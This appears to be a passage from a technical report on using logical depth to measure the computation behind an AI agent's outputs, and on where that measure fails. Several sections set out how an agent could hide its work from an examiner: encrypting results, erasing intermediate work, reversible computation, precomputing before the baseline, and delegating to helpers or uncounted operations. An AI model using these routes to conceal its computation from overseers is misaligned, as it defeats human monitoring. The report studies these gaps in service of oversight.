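- There are no shortcuts, so any program that outputs the conclusion in T steps implies a proof of at most a constant multiple of T steps.

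The last assumption is very restrictive, because printing the conclusion counts as a way to output it (derived here). Suppose a conclusion is 1,000 bits long and its shortest proof takes a billion steps. A program can print the conclusion in about 10,000 steps, so the assumption fails unless the constant is at least 100,000. The assumption therefore excludes exactly the conclusions for which an estimate of effort would be most valuable, those that are short to state but long to prove.

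The theorem's significance level leads to the same result. It is proportional to d log(m + d), where d is the derivation depth and m is the number of stored facts. With a million facts and a depth of a billion, the level is 30 billion bits times a constant. A program that prints a 1,000-bit conclusion easily qualifies at that level, so the conclusion is shallow.

The equivalence can therefore hold only for conclusions roughly as long as their derivations, like those in the preprint's own examples. In one example, each statement joins about √m of the m stored facts with "and", so with a million facts it takes 1,000 steps to build a statement containing 1,001 of them. The earlier preprint, *Information Physics of Intelligence*, also needs assumptions to equate the two quantities. Neither result provides a general way to find a theorem's depth by counting the steps in its proof, and the count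 would in any case leave out the search for the proof.

### What an auditor could claim from a file

If an auditor finds a program that outputs a file in t steps, then nobody with that program needed more than t steps to produce the file. This holds without any unproven conjecture, even if the program is far from the shortest one. If the program is shorter than the file, the difference in length is a lower bound on the file's redundancy. Failing to compress a file shows nothing, since a pseudorandom generator might have produced it.

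Claims about a minimum amount of work need more support. Suppose a file lists 100 numbers of 800 bits, each with its two 400-bit prime factors (this example is derived here). If someone else chose the numbers at random and published them before the agent started, the auditor can treat them as the baseline. A short program can find all the factors by a long calculation. A program that instead stored one factor for each number would be far too long to qualify at s = 3,000, because the stored factors would take 40,000 bits.

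A program with 3,000 bits to spare could use them to store parts of the prime factors. Half the bits of a prime factor are enough to recover the rest quickly, so the program would need 200 bits for each number and could factorise 15 of them this way. The auditor could then report that the file required at least the work of factorising the other 85, provided that no short program factorises numbers of this size faster than the best public methods. The auditor should state that assumption, the baseline, the reference machine and the significance level, and explain that the estimate covers all the computation behind the factors, whoever did it.

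If the agent chose the numbers itself, it could have picked 200 primes and multiplied them in pairs in a fraction of a second, and the file would look the same. An auditor who has only the file and doesn't know where the numbers came from can't rule this out, so they have no grounds for claiming that the factors took substantial work.

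## Can faster hardware, delegation or borrowed results hide effort from the measure?

Neither faster hardware nor delegating the work to another system reduces the logical depth of an agent's output. Borrowed results can hide effort, because even a file that took an enormous calculation to produce is shallow relative to a baseline that already contains a copy. Depth measures the work that a result requires, which can differ greatly from the work the agent did.

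### Faster and parallel chips

Depth is measured in steps on the reference machine, so it does not depend on the agent's own hardware. The 3.6-trillion-step job from the first section takes an hour on one processor and six minutes on another ten times as fast. If the output requires all those steps, its depth is 3.6 trillion in both cases.

Splitting the job among 1,000 processors might cut the time to 3.6 seconds. A serial reference machine, which performs one step at a time, would still need 3.6 trillion steps, but a parallel machine that could run 1,000 processes at once would need only 3.6 billion (derived here). Bennett discussed this choice when a listener asked whether his beer-can pull-tab was as complex as the civilisation that produced it. He replied that on a parallel machine the civilisation is deeper than the pull-tab only if it contains things that are not plausible by-products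 of making beer cans, because the machine can simulate the by-products without taking longer. The difference may be greater on a serial machine. An examiner who wants to estimate total effort rather than elapsed time should therefore use a serial machine.

The type of machine still matters, even though its speed does not. Logical depth needs what *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) calls a reasonable model of computation, and Bennett chose a class of "fast universal Turing machines". Even among reasonable machines, one may need roughly t² steps to simulate t steps of another. Suppose an output has a depth of 10²⁴ steps on the reference machine, the one used to define depth, and the agent's computer performs a billion steps a second. If the two machines match step for step, the agent needed at least 32 million years. If the reference machine is quadratically slower,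 the agent may have needed only 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes (derived here). The examiner therefore has to know roughly how the agent's type of computer compares with the reference machine before converting depth into a minimum amount of work.

Changing the reference machine also changes program lengths by up to a constant that can be large. The physicist Andy Albrecht asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett answered that this causes no problem if the operating system counts as part of the program. If it counts as part of the computer, the computer is no longer simple, and complexities measured on it can differ from the usual ones by the information content of the genome.

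For depth, that constant is too large to ignore (derived here). The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits a letter. On Albrecht's machine it is shallow, because a very short program prints it quickly, even if it is deep on an ordinary machine. Comparing the two machines would require shifting the significance level by up to several billion bits. A shift that large would also allow an ordinary machine to use a program that stores the whole genome and prints it.

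### Quantum computers

A quantum computer could produce some results in far fewer steps than any known classical method. Recovering a 1,024-bit prime from the product of two such primes, as in an earlier example, appears to take an enormous number of classical steps. Shor's algorithm, a quantum factorising method, would need something like 10 billion basic operations, not counting error correction, because its running time grows roughly as the cube of the length of the number being factorised.

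The slow growth law would still hold on a classical reference machine, because that machine could take an enormously long time to simulate the quantum computer step by step. But the examiner could no longer treat classical depth as a lower limit on the number of quantum operations (derived here).

The Bitcoin example is less extreme. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts. A header that takes 2⁷⁹ attempts would need about 6 × 10¹¹ quantum steps, and a chain of 1,000 such headers about 6 × 10¹⁴. The earlier estimate for such a chain was 7.6 × 10²⁵ hashes, so a miner with a suitable quantum computer could do about a hundred billion times less work than estimated (derived here).

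One response is to define depth on a quantum reference machine. *The information-theoretical viewpoint on the physical complexity of classical and quantum objects* credits Michael Nielsen with first proposing a quantum version of logical depth, and defines one using a universal quantum computer. Researchers have debated whether programs for such a computer should consist of ordinary or quantum bits.

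A quantum version of logical depth would be a safer lower limit but often a much weaker one (derived here). By that measure, the prime factor would be shallow relative to the product, even if the agent had spent years finding it on an ordinary computer. The examiner would have to decide which kind of hardware the agent could have used, and might not be able to tell from the output alone.

### Steps required and steps spent

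Depth leaves out any steps that an agent wastes, and Sunehag describes a case in which a shortcut is easy to prove. Each cell in a row holds 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. After two steps, the neighbour's original value has entered the calculation twice and cancelled out, so a cell depends only on its own original value and that of the cell two places to the right. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 2ⁿ steps a cell depends only on its own original value and that of the cell 2ⁿ places to the right.

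Sunehag uses this shortcut to find a single cell, but it also works for a whole row (the figures below are this report's own). Suppose the baseline is a row of 2²¹ random cells, about two million, and the agent has to print the first 2²⁰ cells after 2²⁰ steps. Simulating every step takes about 1.6 trillion updates, while the shortcut takes about one million comparisons. The output is therefore shallow relative to the starting row, even if the agent missed the shortcut and performed all 1.6 trillion updates.

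Language models that generate and test several answers can also do different amounts of work for the same result. In another of Sunehag's examples, one version of a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts and another in 40 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of a correct answer, the first version must be allowed up to 22 attempts and the second up to five. If both eventually return the same answer, we can't tell from its depth which version produced it or how many attempts failed (derived here).

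It is generally hard to know how much of a long computation was avoidable. Bennett notes that a system with N bits of memory can run for about 2ᴺ steps before it must repeat itself. Nobody has proved that such a system can produce anything that requires nearly so many steps. A more efficient method might predict the outcome of every such run in time polynomial in N, although most specialists doubt it. Bennett adds that if cryptographically strong pseudorandom generators exist, as many specialists believe, systems with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs.

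### Work done by helpers

Suppose an agent receives the 100 published numbers from the previous section, spends a second writing instructions, and has another system find their prime factors. A meter on the agent's processor would record one second. The file is the same as if the agent had done everything itself, so the auditor would still conclude that producing it took at least the work of factorising 85 numbers, if no faster method exists.

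Sunehag has a related result for work done in stages. If a system can reproduce the final achievement from the original starting point, under the same limit on outside information, then the achievement's depth from that point is at most the total work of all the stages plus any extra work the reproduction needs. So dividing a job among helpers can't reduce their combined work below that depth minus the extra work (derived here).

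A helper's work counts only if it affects the object the examiner measures. If an agent submits a one-page summary while its helper's designs are stored on another server, the depth of the summary is a poor measure of the depth of the designs. The examiner could avoid this by measuring the depth of the whole world's state after the agent finishes, relative to its state beforehand. Then the work of the helper, and of any helpers it used in turn, would count wherever it had shaped the outcome.

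Coordination can take a lot of work without changing the result. In an example from Sunehag, two components each receive one bit and have to report whether the bits differ. A single process that has both bits needs five operations. Two components with established roles need 13, because one has to send its bit to the other. Without established roles they need 18, because both send their bits and both report the answer. The answer is the same in every case, so a result-based measure can't count the extra eight or 13 operations (derived here).

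The difference can also be large in practice. Sunehag cites the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of results that OpenAI published for groups of agents. Ord estimated that, to reach the same score on a benchmark called SEC-Bench Pro, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, and sixteen needed about four times as many. The group of sixteen might still finish sooner than the single agent.

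### Who did the work?

Measuring the whole world includes delegated work, but also everything that other people, machines and natural processes have done since the baseline. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* encountered the same difficulty with penalties on thinking. The depth of the world state gives no way to separate the work of an agent's delegates from everyone else's (derived here).

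Suppose, for illustration, that an agent performs 10¹⁵ steps in a day while all other computers together perform 10²⁵. If the results of all that work survive and no shortcut exists, the agent's share of the day's depth is one part in ten billion. The examiner could leave out changes that had nothing to do with the agent, but would need a record of what happened to identify them, because the final state doesn't contain that information.

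To study stored information, Sunehag removes or replaces one component, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the work needed. The same kind of comparison for an agent would use a world in which the agent never acted, but the examiner would have to know how that world would have developed.

Even that knowledge wouldn't always let us divide the work sensibly (derived here). Suppose an agent asks two helpers to factorise the same number, and either would have finished the job alone. Removing either helper leaves the result unchanged, so each one's measured contribution is zero, although together they account for the whole result. Sunehag similarly points out that the savings from several stored components don't always add up when measured separately.

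Depth can therefore help an examiner who wants to limit the total computation behind an outcome, but not one who needs to know which agent was responsible.

### The chess endgame table

A chess endgame table records whether each position with few pieces is won, drawn or lost. As Sunehag points out, the rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry, so the table has a short description, but generating it from that description takes extensive computation.

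This example is the report's own, and its figures are assumed. A table stores two bits for each of a trillion positions, so it contains 2 trillion bits. A 10,000-bit program can calculate it in 10¹⁵ steps, and no comparably short program is much faster. The table therefore has nearly 2 trillion bits of redundancy, so the examiner can comfortably choose a significance level of several thousand bits. At that level, the table's depth is about 10¹⁵ steps.

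If the baseline contains a copy of the table, a short program can find the copy and print it. Even in a record of the world that is 10²⁴ bits long, giving the location takes only about 80 bits, well within the significance level. The depth falls to the time needed to copy the table, roughly 2 × 10¹² steps.

| What the agent did | Steps spent by the agent | Depth given only the rules of chess | Depth given a world with a copy |
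|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the table | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Had a helper calculate it | A few billion | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Copied it | 2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹² |

The depth depends on the baseline, not on what the agent did. If the baseline includes only the rules of chess, an agent that downloads the table appears to have done 500 times as much work as it did. If the baseline includes the copy, the depth doesn't count the work of an agent that calculates the whole table again. In the last column, depth is still a valid lower limit on the combined work of the agent and any helper, but it understates that work by a factor of 500 if either of them calculated the table.

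Borrowing a method has a different effect from borrowing a result. Sunehag mentions that a programmer can call a routine from the NumPy library to solve a system of linear equations without writing the procedure. The computer still has to carry out the calculation. The program used to measure the solution's depth can include any short method, whether or not the method is in the baseline. Depth therefore includes the calculation but not the years someone may have spent discovering the method (derived here).

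Training a model can turn one kind of borrowing into the other. Sunehag cites a neural network that learned from the values a chess engine's search had assigned to moves, and could then play strongly without searching. If an agent uses this network to choose millions of moves, each move takes only one network calculation relative to a baseline that includes the trained network. Relative to the world before training, all the moves together could require either a great deal of search or training a network first, whichever takes less computation (derived here).

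### Which baseline should an examiner use?

The natural baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. It excludes the agent's own training and any borrowed results that already existed. But the agent also gets credit for any borrowed result that first appeared later. If somebody else publishes an endgame table on the second day and the agent copies it on the third, the table counts as deep relative to the first day.

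The baseline can also include results that the agent could not use (derived here). The only existing copy of the endgame table might be on a locked server. An agent that calculated the table itself would have had no easier method, but a program with access to the complete world state could read the copy. The examiner could restrict the baseline to information within the agent's reach, but this would require a record of the agent's permissions and contacts, so the measure would no longer depend on the result alone.

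An agent could exploit a late baseline by working in advance. It might calculate the table on Monday, save it privately, and officially start the job on Tuesday. If the examiner uses Tuesday's world as the baseline, which already contains the table, the table is shallow. Moving the baseline to Sunday would count Monday's calculation, but also everything else anyone did that day (derived here).

Leaving out the baseline would be worse, because the depth of the existing world could hide almost anything an agent added. When a listener asked Bennett to compare the pull-tab with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he replied that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". Both contain evidence of biological and cultural evolution, and the palace may also contain evidence of other processes.

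Suppose, for illustration, that the world before the agent acted had a depth of 10⁴⁰ steps and the agent performed 10²⁰. By the slow growth law, the agent could increase the world's depth by at most about one part in 10²⁰, apart from the usual adjustment to the significance level. A small change in that level, or in the reference machine, could easily have a larger effect. On the Busy Beaver scale, the agent's contribution may disappear. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* shows that, on this scale, the depth of a pair x and y can be expressed as the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y relative to x. This report applies that result by taking x as the existing world and y as the agent's output. The output then adds depth only when its depth relative to the world exceeds the depth of the world itself.

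Another problem with subtracting the world's earlier depth from its later depth is that depth can fall. Bennett acknowledged this when Albrecht asked what happens after the bacteria in a flask die. Once they have decayed completely into carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances, the contents are shallow again. An agent could therefore do a great deal of work while the world's depth fell. Conditional depth avoids the subtraction by taking the earlier world as given and counting only the steps needed to reach the later state.

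### Sunehag's framework

Sunehag's framework, published in October 2026, offers a more flexible way to state what an agent starts with. Its main change is to use two machines where Bennett used one. A fixed reference machine determines the lengths of descriptions, while the system under evaluation determines the work. That system might be a chess engine, a language model or a group of agents.

The system starts in a state r, which includes everything stored inside it, such as programs, trained parameters and saved results. It receives a public statement of the task and possibly an additional input p, such as a hint. A test decides whether the output is good enough. The least work from state r, with at most λ bits of additional input, is

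wᵣ(λ) = min{Work(r, p) : |p| ≤ λ and the output passes the test}.

If no permitted input leads to success, the least work is infinite. A larger λ allows more inputs, so it can reduce the least work but never increase it.

To define depth, Sunehag links the length of the input to the reference machine. Let C be the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce an acceptable output, given the statement of the task. The depth from state r is

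dᵣ(s) = wᵣ(C + s),

where s is again a number of bits of slack. If only one output is acceptable, the system is the reference machine itself and nothing else is in storage, this becomes the near-shortest version of depth, conditional on the task.

Separating the machines removes one of the problems with changing the reference machine. If the new machine changes C by at most c bits, and d′ is the depth that uses the new value, then for any s of at least c,

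d′ᵣ(s + c) ≤ dᵣ(s) ≤ d′ᵣ(s − c).

There is no polynomial slowdown, because both sides count work on the same system. But the system's design now affects the count, which is a disadvantage for an examiner. If the examiner counts operations, doubling a chip's clock speed makes no difference, but a new chip that does in one operation what used to take a hundred could reduce the count a hundredfold (derived here).

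### Hints and stored results

Sunehag's search for the one n-bit string that a checking program accepts, described in the first section, shows how additional input replaces work. The system takes the input p as the beginning of the answer and tries every possible ending in order. In his worst case the correct string consists entirely of ones, so the system always reaches it last. If each test counts as one unit of work and everything else is free, then for λ up to n,

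wᵣ(λ) = 2^(n − λ).

Every additional bit of the answer therefore halves the work. For a 40-bit answer, the figures are as follows.

| Bits of the answer supplied | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 30 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 |

By the same relation, if a system can run only w tests, the number of bits it needs is n minus the whole-number part of log₂ w.

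Since a short fixed program can find the answer, C is at most a constant c. The depth is therefore at least 2^(n − c − s) tests for this search procedure when c + s ≤ n. With n = 5,000, c = 3,000 and s = 1,000, this is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests (figures derived here).

A small hint can hide a lot of delegated work. Suppose a helper tries a model with 1,000 different random seeds, finds one that gives the right answer, and sends that seed's number to the agent. The number takes about ten bits, but it saves the agent up to 999 failed runs (derived here). Sunehag treats the search for a favourable seed as a separate process, and says that both the search's work and the information it selects must count.

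Stored results can save work in the same way. Sunehag calls a stored component work-reducing information if the system needs less work with it than without it, while everything else stays the same. If r⁺ is the state with the component and r⁻ is the state without it, the saving is

wᵣ₋(λ) − wᵣ₊(λ).

For a chess engine, the component could be an endgame table. He distinguishes adding the table to the engine's state from giving the engine a hint about one position, and from raising the limit on hint length. All three can reduce the work needed for the same move. If the limit is generous, the table can appear useless because the hint may already contain the relevant entry.

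The saving does not include the work of building the table. Sunehag defines acquisition depth to measure that work, as the depth of the task of producing a state with the required capability. Acquisition depth depends on the starting point. For example, fine-tuning a pretrained language model can require much less work than training one from scratch. Any actual training run that stays within the permitted amount of input gives an upper limit on the least work needed to acquire the capability.

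Another of his examples shows how a system can reduce its work by saving its results at every stage. The system has to report whether a growing string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If it starts afresh, it needs n + 1 units of work for a string of n bits. If it keeps the previous answer and its place in the string, it needs only two units at each stage. Over 1,000 stages, that is 2,000 units of work, compared with 501,500 if it starts afresh every time.

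An examiner who adds up separate measurements in this case could seriously overstate the work done (derived here). The final answer has a depth of 1,001 from the original state, which is consistent with the 2,000 units of work the system performed. But the depths of all 1,000 answers from the original state add up to 501,500, about 250 times the work done. To avoid counting the same work repeatedly, the examiner should measure all the results together or move the baseline forward after each one.

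### Where does the system end?

Sunehag asks anyone making a comparison to first fix the boundary between the system and its surroundings. He explains the consequences of different boundaries but does not say which one is correct.

Language models often run inside a controller, a program that writes prompts, checks the answers and decides whether to try again. All of that counts as the system's work if the boundary includes the controller, but if the boundary includes only the model, the controller's work isn't counted and its prompts are inputs. An endgame table can likewise be treated as part of the system's state or as an external resource. A lookup takes work in both cases, but only a table inside the boundary can count as work-reducing information.

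Delegation can therefore still lower the figure in Sunehag's framework (derived here). Suppose an agent consults a helper that spends a year on a problem and replies with 100 bits. If the boundary surrounds only the agent, the reply uses up 100 bits of the input allowance and the helper's year does not count. In the search example, those bits could reduce the number of tests the agent runs by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. A boundary that includes the helper would count the year, but the figure would then describe the agent and helper together.

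The boundary also includes a start date, and work done before it belongs to the initial conditions. Counting that work requires an earlier start date. Sunehag discusses this for AI development, where public code and training tasks may embody years of work done outside the laboratory. He also recommends counting human and machine work separately, because a new system can reduce the researchers' hours while increasing total computation.

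Finally, someone has to choose which operations count. In the search example, only tests count, so reading the task and writing the answer don't. Sunehag's general definition allows such selective rules, and even lets a system run forever while doing only a finite amount of counted work. Under such a rule, an agent could move its computation into operations that aren't counted, much as it could move computation away from an ordinary meter (derived here).

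An examiner who has only the output cannot calculate the depth from a given state, because that also requires knowing the system and everything stored in it. With access to the system, the examiner could easily find an upper limit, because one successful run is enough, as Sunehag notes. A lower limit has to cover every permitted input that leads to success, so the examiner would again need a mathematical argument or an unproven assumption that no shortcut exists.

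## Can an agent think hard and leave a shallow result?

An agent can do any amount of computation and still leave a shallow result. The slow growth law doesn't rule this out, because it only prevents fast processes from making deep objects. The agent's answer may be too short to carry evidence of the work, or it may look random. The agent can also encrypt the answer or erase its intermediate work. Measuring depth with the problem given as a baseline helps in some of these cases, and examining the agent's memory along with its answer helps in others.

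### A one-bit answer

Suppose an agent spends a year searching a bridge design for flaws and reports that it found none. A tiny program can print that report, or the opposite one, so the report is shallow however long the search took. It is still shallow when the design is supplied as a baseline, because the program can ignore the design. An agent that thinks for a year and then decides to do nothing leaves even less to examine (derived here).

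Many such answers together can provide evidence, but only if they are hard to summarise. In an example derived here, an agent settles 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each taking a trillion steps with no shortcut. If half the answers are yes, storing them takes about 10,000 bits. A program with 3,000 bits to spare can store about 3,000 answers and must compute the other 7,000. At s = 3,000, the list therefore has a depth of roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ steps relative to the questions.

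If only one answer in a hundred is yes, a list of the yes answers takes about 800 bits. A program containing that list qualifies at s = 3,000, so the whole set of answers is shallow, even though the agent did just as much work. Searches for rare faults usually have answers this lopsided.

### Two primes from 30 GPU-years of work

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of an 896-bit challenge number in September 2026. It is the largest publicly confirmed result of its kind. Claude helped adapt an open-source program to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, about 30 GPU-years in total.

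The answer is two primes of about 448 bits each, which together fit into 112 bytes. Primes are fairly common at that size, so knowing that both numbers are prime shortens their description by only about 20 bits. The pair is therefore nearly incompressible, and shallow by itself (derived here).

Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that factorising a 2,048-bit product, the minimum size now recommended for RSA, would take roughly 10¹⁰ times the effort of factorising RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Eric Lu of Cognition factorised RSA-260 using about 4,900 GPU-days, worth around $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Multiplying those GPU-days by Cook's estimate gives about 130 billion GPU-years for the 2,048-bit product (derived here). Its two factors would still be shallow, with a combined length of 256 bytes.

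### Supplying the product

Supplying the product as a baseline makes the pair deep, as in the earlier example of a single prime. At s = 100, the conditional depth is the time it takes to factorise the product with about 100 bits of help.

A good hint can save a surprising amount of that time. The elliptic-curve method of factorising tries one algebraic curve after another, and succeeds quickly when a number associated with the curve has only small prime factors. Very few curves work for primes this large, but a hint can specify one that does. The table gives estimates for a 2,048-bit product. They exclude the length of the factorising program. The first row combines Cook's figure with the usual one quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. The other rows are this report's own estimates, based on standard assumptions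 about how often curves work.

| Length of hint | Content of hint | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2¹⁰⁷ to 2¹¹² operations |
| 100 bits | A curve that works | About 10¹⁶ multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers |
| 200 bits | A curve that works much faster | About 10¹⁰ such multiplications |
| 512 bits | Half the bits of one prime | A quick calculation |

A multiplication of this size takes about 2,000 basic operations, so the 100-bit hint cuts the work more than a trillionfold. The remaining work would still take centuries at a billion operations a second. But a single product can't support a significance level in the thousands of bits, because a hint that long could contain the answer. As with Bitcoin headers, the examiner needs to assess many products together, so that the hint provides only a few bits for each.

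These hints also make the earlier estimate for 100 published 800-bit numbers too high. Spreading 3,000 bits evenly gives each number a 30-bit hint, and factorising all 100 then probably takes hundreds of times less work than factorising 85 of them without hints (derived here).

This assumes that no faster method exists. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found one. *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that an Anthropic paper some people expected to break RSA turned out not to concern it. If a laboratory secretly had a faster method, outside examiners would overestimate the depth of every such answer (derived here).

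A theoretical breakthrough might not change the practical estimate. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical factoring method whose running time is the tenth power of the number's length in bits. The method would count as fast in theory, but factoring a 2,048-bit product would take about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, no improvement on the first row of the table.

Google claims that its Cogentic system has improved on the best guaranteed upper limit on factorising time, set in 1992 (Exame, *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática*, 2026). Others have yet to check the proof. With the constants reported, the new limit would beat the old one only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits (derived here, ignoring smaller terms). Even if the proof is correct, an examiner would still need a lower limit on factorising time.

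### A message under a one-time pad

In a 2014 comment on the proposal to base a superintelligence's objective on logical depth relative to human history, a reader described a way to hide depth. Alice wants to send a deep message that Bob, a spy on the other side, will take for a shallow one. She encrypts it with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, by flipping each bit where the pad has a 1. Anyone with the pad can undo this in a single pass, but Bob sees only noise. The commenter called this almost the opposite of the slow growth law, because a deep object becomes shallow very quickly.

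The encrypted message is actually shallow, not just shallow as far as Bob can tell (derived here). A random pad makes every possible encrypted message equally likely, so the message is almost certainly incompressible. The endgame table in the earlier example took 10¹⁵ steps to calculate. Encrypting its 2 trillion bits takes only a few trillion more, and a program that simply prints the encrypted file is then about as short as any that produces it. Supplying the rules of chess doesn't allow a much shorter program, because the rules contain no information about the pad.

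The commenter added that a less random pad would also do, provided Bob never learns how to separate it from the message. Most real encryption works like this, stretching a key of perhaps 256 bits into a pad as long as the message. Unlike a one-time pad, which removes the depth from the file, this kind of encryption only hides it (derived here). A short program containing the key can quickly decrypt the table. Under the slow growth law, a short, fast program can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, so the encrypted table must also be deep, apart from a shift in the significance level to cover the key and the program. If the cipher is secure, an examiner without the key has no feasible way to discover that depth.

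An agent that wants to use the table again has to keep the pad somewhere. The encrypted file and the pad are deep together, like the pair of noisy strings in Bennett's example, so an examiner who could inspect everything the agent stored would find the evidence. If the agent destroys every copy of the pad, it removes the evidence but can no longer recover the table from the file.

### Erased working and thermal equilibrium

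An agent can leave a shallow result by deleting its work, which is simpler than encrypting it. For example, it could calculate the entire endgame table, report whether one position is won, drawn or lost, and overwrite the rest with zeros. This would leave a two-bit answer and a shallow block of memory.

Ordinary erasure passes information into the surroundings as heat, where it might survive for a time in scrambled form. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, explains why the information eventually stops being evidence. He uses a simulated row of cells that changes by a reversible rule, so each state has only one possible predecessor. At first the row grows deeper the longer it runs, because the best explanation of its state is a simulation of its history.

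Eventually the row reaches equilibrium. If it then runs for a random time comparable to the time it would need to return to its starting point, its state usually becomes shallow. A program that simulated the true history would have to include the exact number of steps, which takes about as many bits as the row itself. The true history is therefore no more plausible as an explanation of the state than a program that prints the state verbatim.

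This happens only if the run is extraordinarily long. For a row of 1,000 cells, a random time of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps takes about 1,000 bits to specify, but a random time within the first trillion steps takes only about 40. A row stopped that early could look thoroughly disordered and still have about 960 bits of redundancy, minus the length of the simulation program, so it might be deep (derived here).

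Information also escapes from real surroundings. Bennett, citing work by Jess Riedel and Wojciech Zurek, notes that sunlight reflected from objects on Earth carries away many copies of information about their positions. If the light escapes into space, those records last indefinitely, but nobody can retrieve them. An examiner measuring "the world" would have to leave them out, even if they contained traces of the agent's work (derived here).

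An agent could also avoid leaving traces of its computation in the heat it gives off. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can work out an answer, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards until the rest of its memory is as it was at the start. If an ideal machine did this, the agent and its surroundings would end up containing the answer and no other evidence of the calculation. The application to depth is derived here.

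### Examining the agent's memory

When working files survive, they can be much better evidence of the computation than the answer is. Root.cz describes in detail what Lu's factorisation of RSA-260 produced along the way. The longest stage used 3,813 of the 4,900 GPU-days and collected about 8.3 billion distinct "relations", pieces of arithmetic that the program later combined to find the factors.

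Even at ten bits each, storing those relations would take 83 billion bits. A program containing only the 862-bit product and the search method could regenerate them, but it would have to repeat the search, and there is no known way to use the primes to shorten it. If no faster method exists, the collection is therefore very deep at any significance level an examiner would use. A memory containing only the product and its two factors is shallow, because a program can store the primes and multiply them (derived here).

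The table compares the two remedies, supplying the problem as a baseline and measuring the agent's memory and surroundings as well as its answer.

| What the agent leaves | Supplying the problem | Including memory and surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A one-bit answer | Doesn't help | Helps if detailed records of the search survive |
| Two random-looking primes | Helps, given enough products together | Helps if intermediate results survive |
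| A file under a one-time pad | Doesn't help | Helps if a copy of the pad survives |
| An answer and erased working | Helps only if the answer is long enough | Doesn't help |

Inspecting the agent once, after it has finished, is still a result-based measure because the examiner needs no record of events. But the agent decides what to leave for the examiner and can delete its intermediate work. To preserve that work, the examiner would have to either require the agent to keep logs or copy the agent's memory repeatedly while it runs. Both would involve observing the process, so the measure would become process-based (derived here).

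Depth might still be useful for checking such logs because, by the slow growth law, an agent can't fabricate a deep log with little computation, though it can leave out work it did.

### Crypticity

Crypticity is a measure from computational mechanics, the study of how physical processes store and transform information. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) describes it as the amount of stored information hidden from observations. It is the difference between a process's statistical complexity, the least information the process must store to generate its future behaviour, and its excess entropy, the information its past outputs share with its future ones. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009) shows that these two quantities are generally not equal. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) warns that researchers who use excess entropy to diagnose a complex system may therefore misjudge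 its internal structure.

For example (derived here), a small machine prints 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1 it tosses a fair coin to choose the next digit, and after a 0 it always prints a 1. It only has to store whether its last digit was a 0, which is true a third of the time, so it needs about 0.92 bits of memory on average.

Someone who starts watching now can recover only part of this. If the next digit is a 0, the digit before it must have been a 1. If the next digit is a 1, the digit before it was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, and no later digit will show which it was. This case occurs two thirds of the time, so on average about 0.25 bits can be recovered and 0.67 bits, the crypticity, stay hidden.

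Crypticity measures only the machine's hidden memory, so it would still be 0.67 bits if the machine performed a trillion unnecessary steps before printing each digit (derived here).

The basic version also doesn't count memory that a process could do without. A machine that prints coin flips needs to store nothing, so its crypticity is zero even if it keeps a copy of its last 1,000 flips. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) extends the measure to a particular model of a process, counting the information about the past that the model's internal state holds but does not pass on to the future. For the machine with the copy, that comes to 1,000 bits (derived here). An examiner who has only the outputs can't calculate this, because it requires knowing how the machine works inside.

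### Language models that loop

Most reasoning models do extra computation by writing more tokens. Other models can repeat some of their layers several times before producing each token, which adds computation without lengthening the text (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026).

One such model is Huginn-3.5B, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained on 800 billion tokens. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn improves on reasoning benchmarks by using up to 50 loops, with an effective computing budget equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model, about 14 times its size. If the answer is one word, neither its token count nor its depth shows whether the model used one loop or 50 (derived here).

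The quality of an answer is also an unreliable guide to how much computation produced it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that performance typically peaks at a particular number of loops and falls sharply beyond it, so a worse answer could have taken more computation.

The depth of a longer text can also fail to reflect the extra loops, as an example derived here shows. Suppose a looped model writes 1,000 tokens with 50 loops each, always choosing the most probable token, and the examiner supplies the prompt and the trained model as a baseline. Suppose the same model with five loops predicts the text well enough that corrections take only two bits per token. A program that runs five loops and stores 2,000 bits of corrections then qualifies at s = 3,000, so the text's depth at that s is at most about a tenth of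 the work the model did.

The loops leave a temporary trace in memory. *LoopCoder-v2* notes that standard implementations save intermediate values separately for every loop, so 50 loops use about 50 times as much memory for them as one loop. An examiner could work out the number of loops from those values, but would have to copy them before the system discarded them.

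## What would an agent do if depth were rewarded or penalised?

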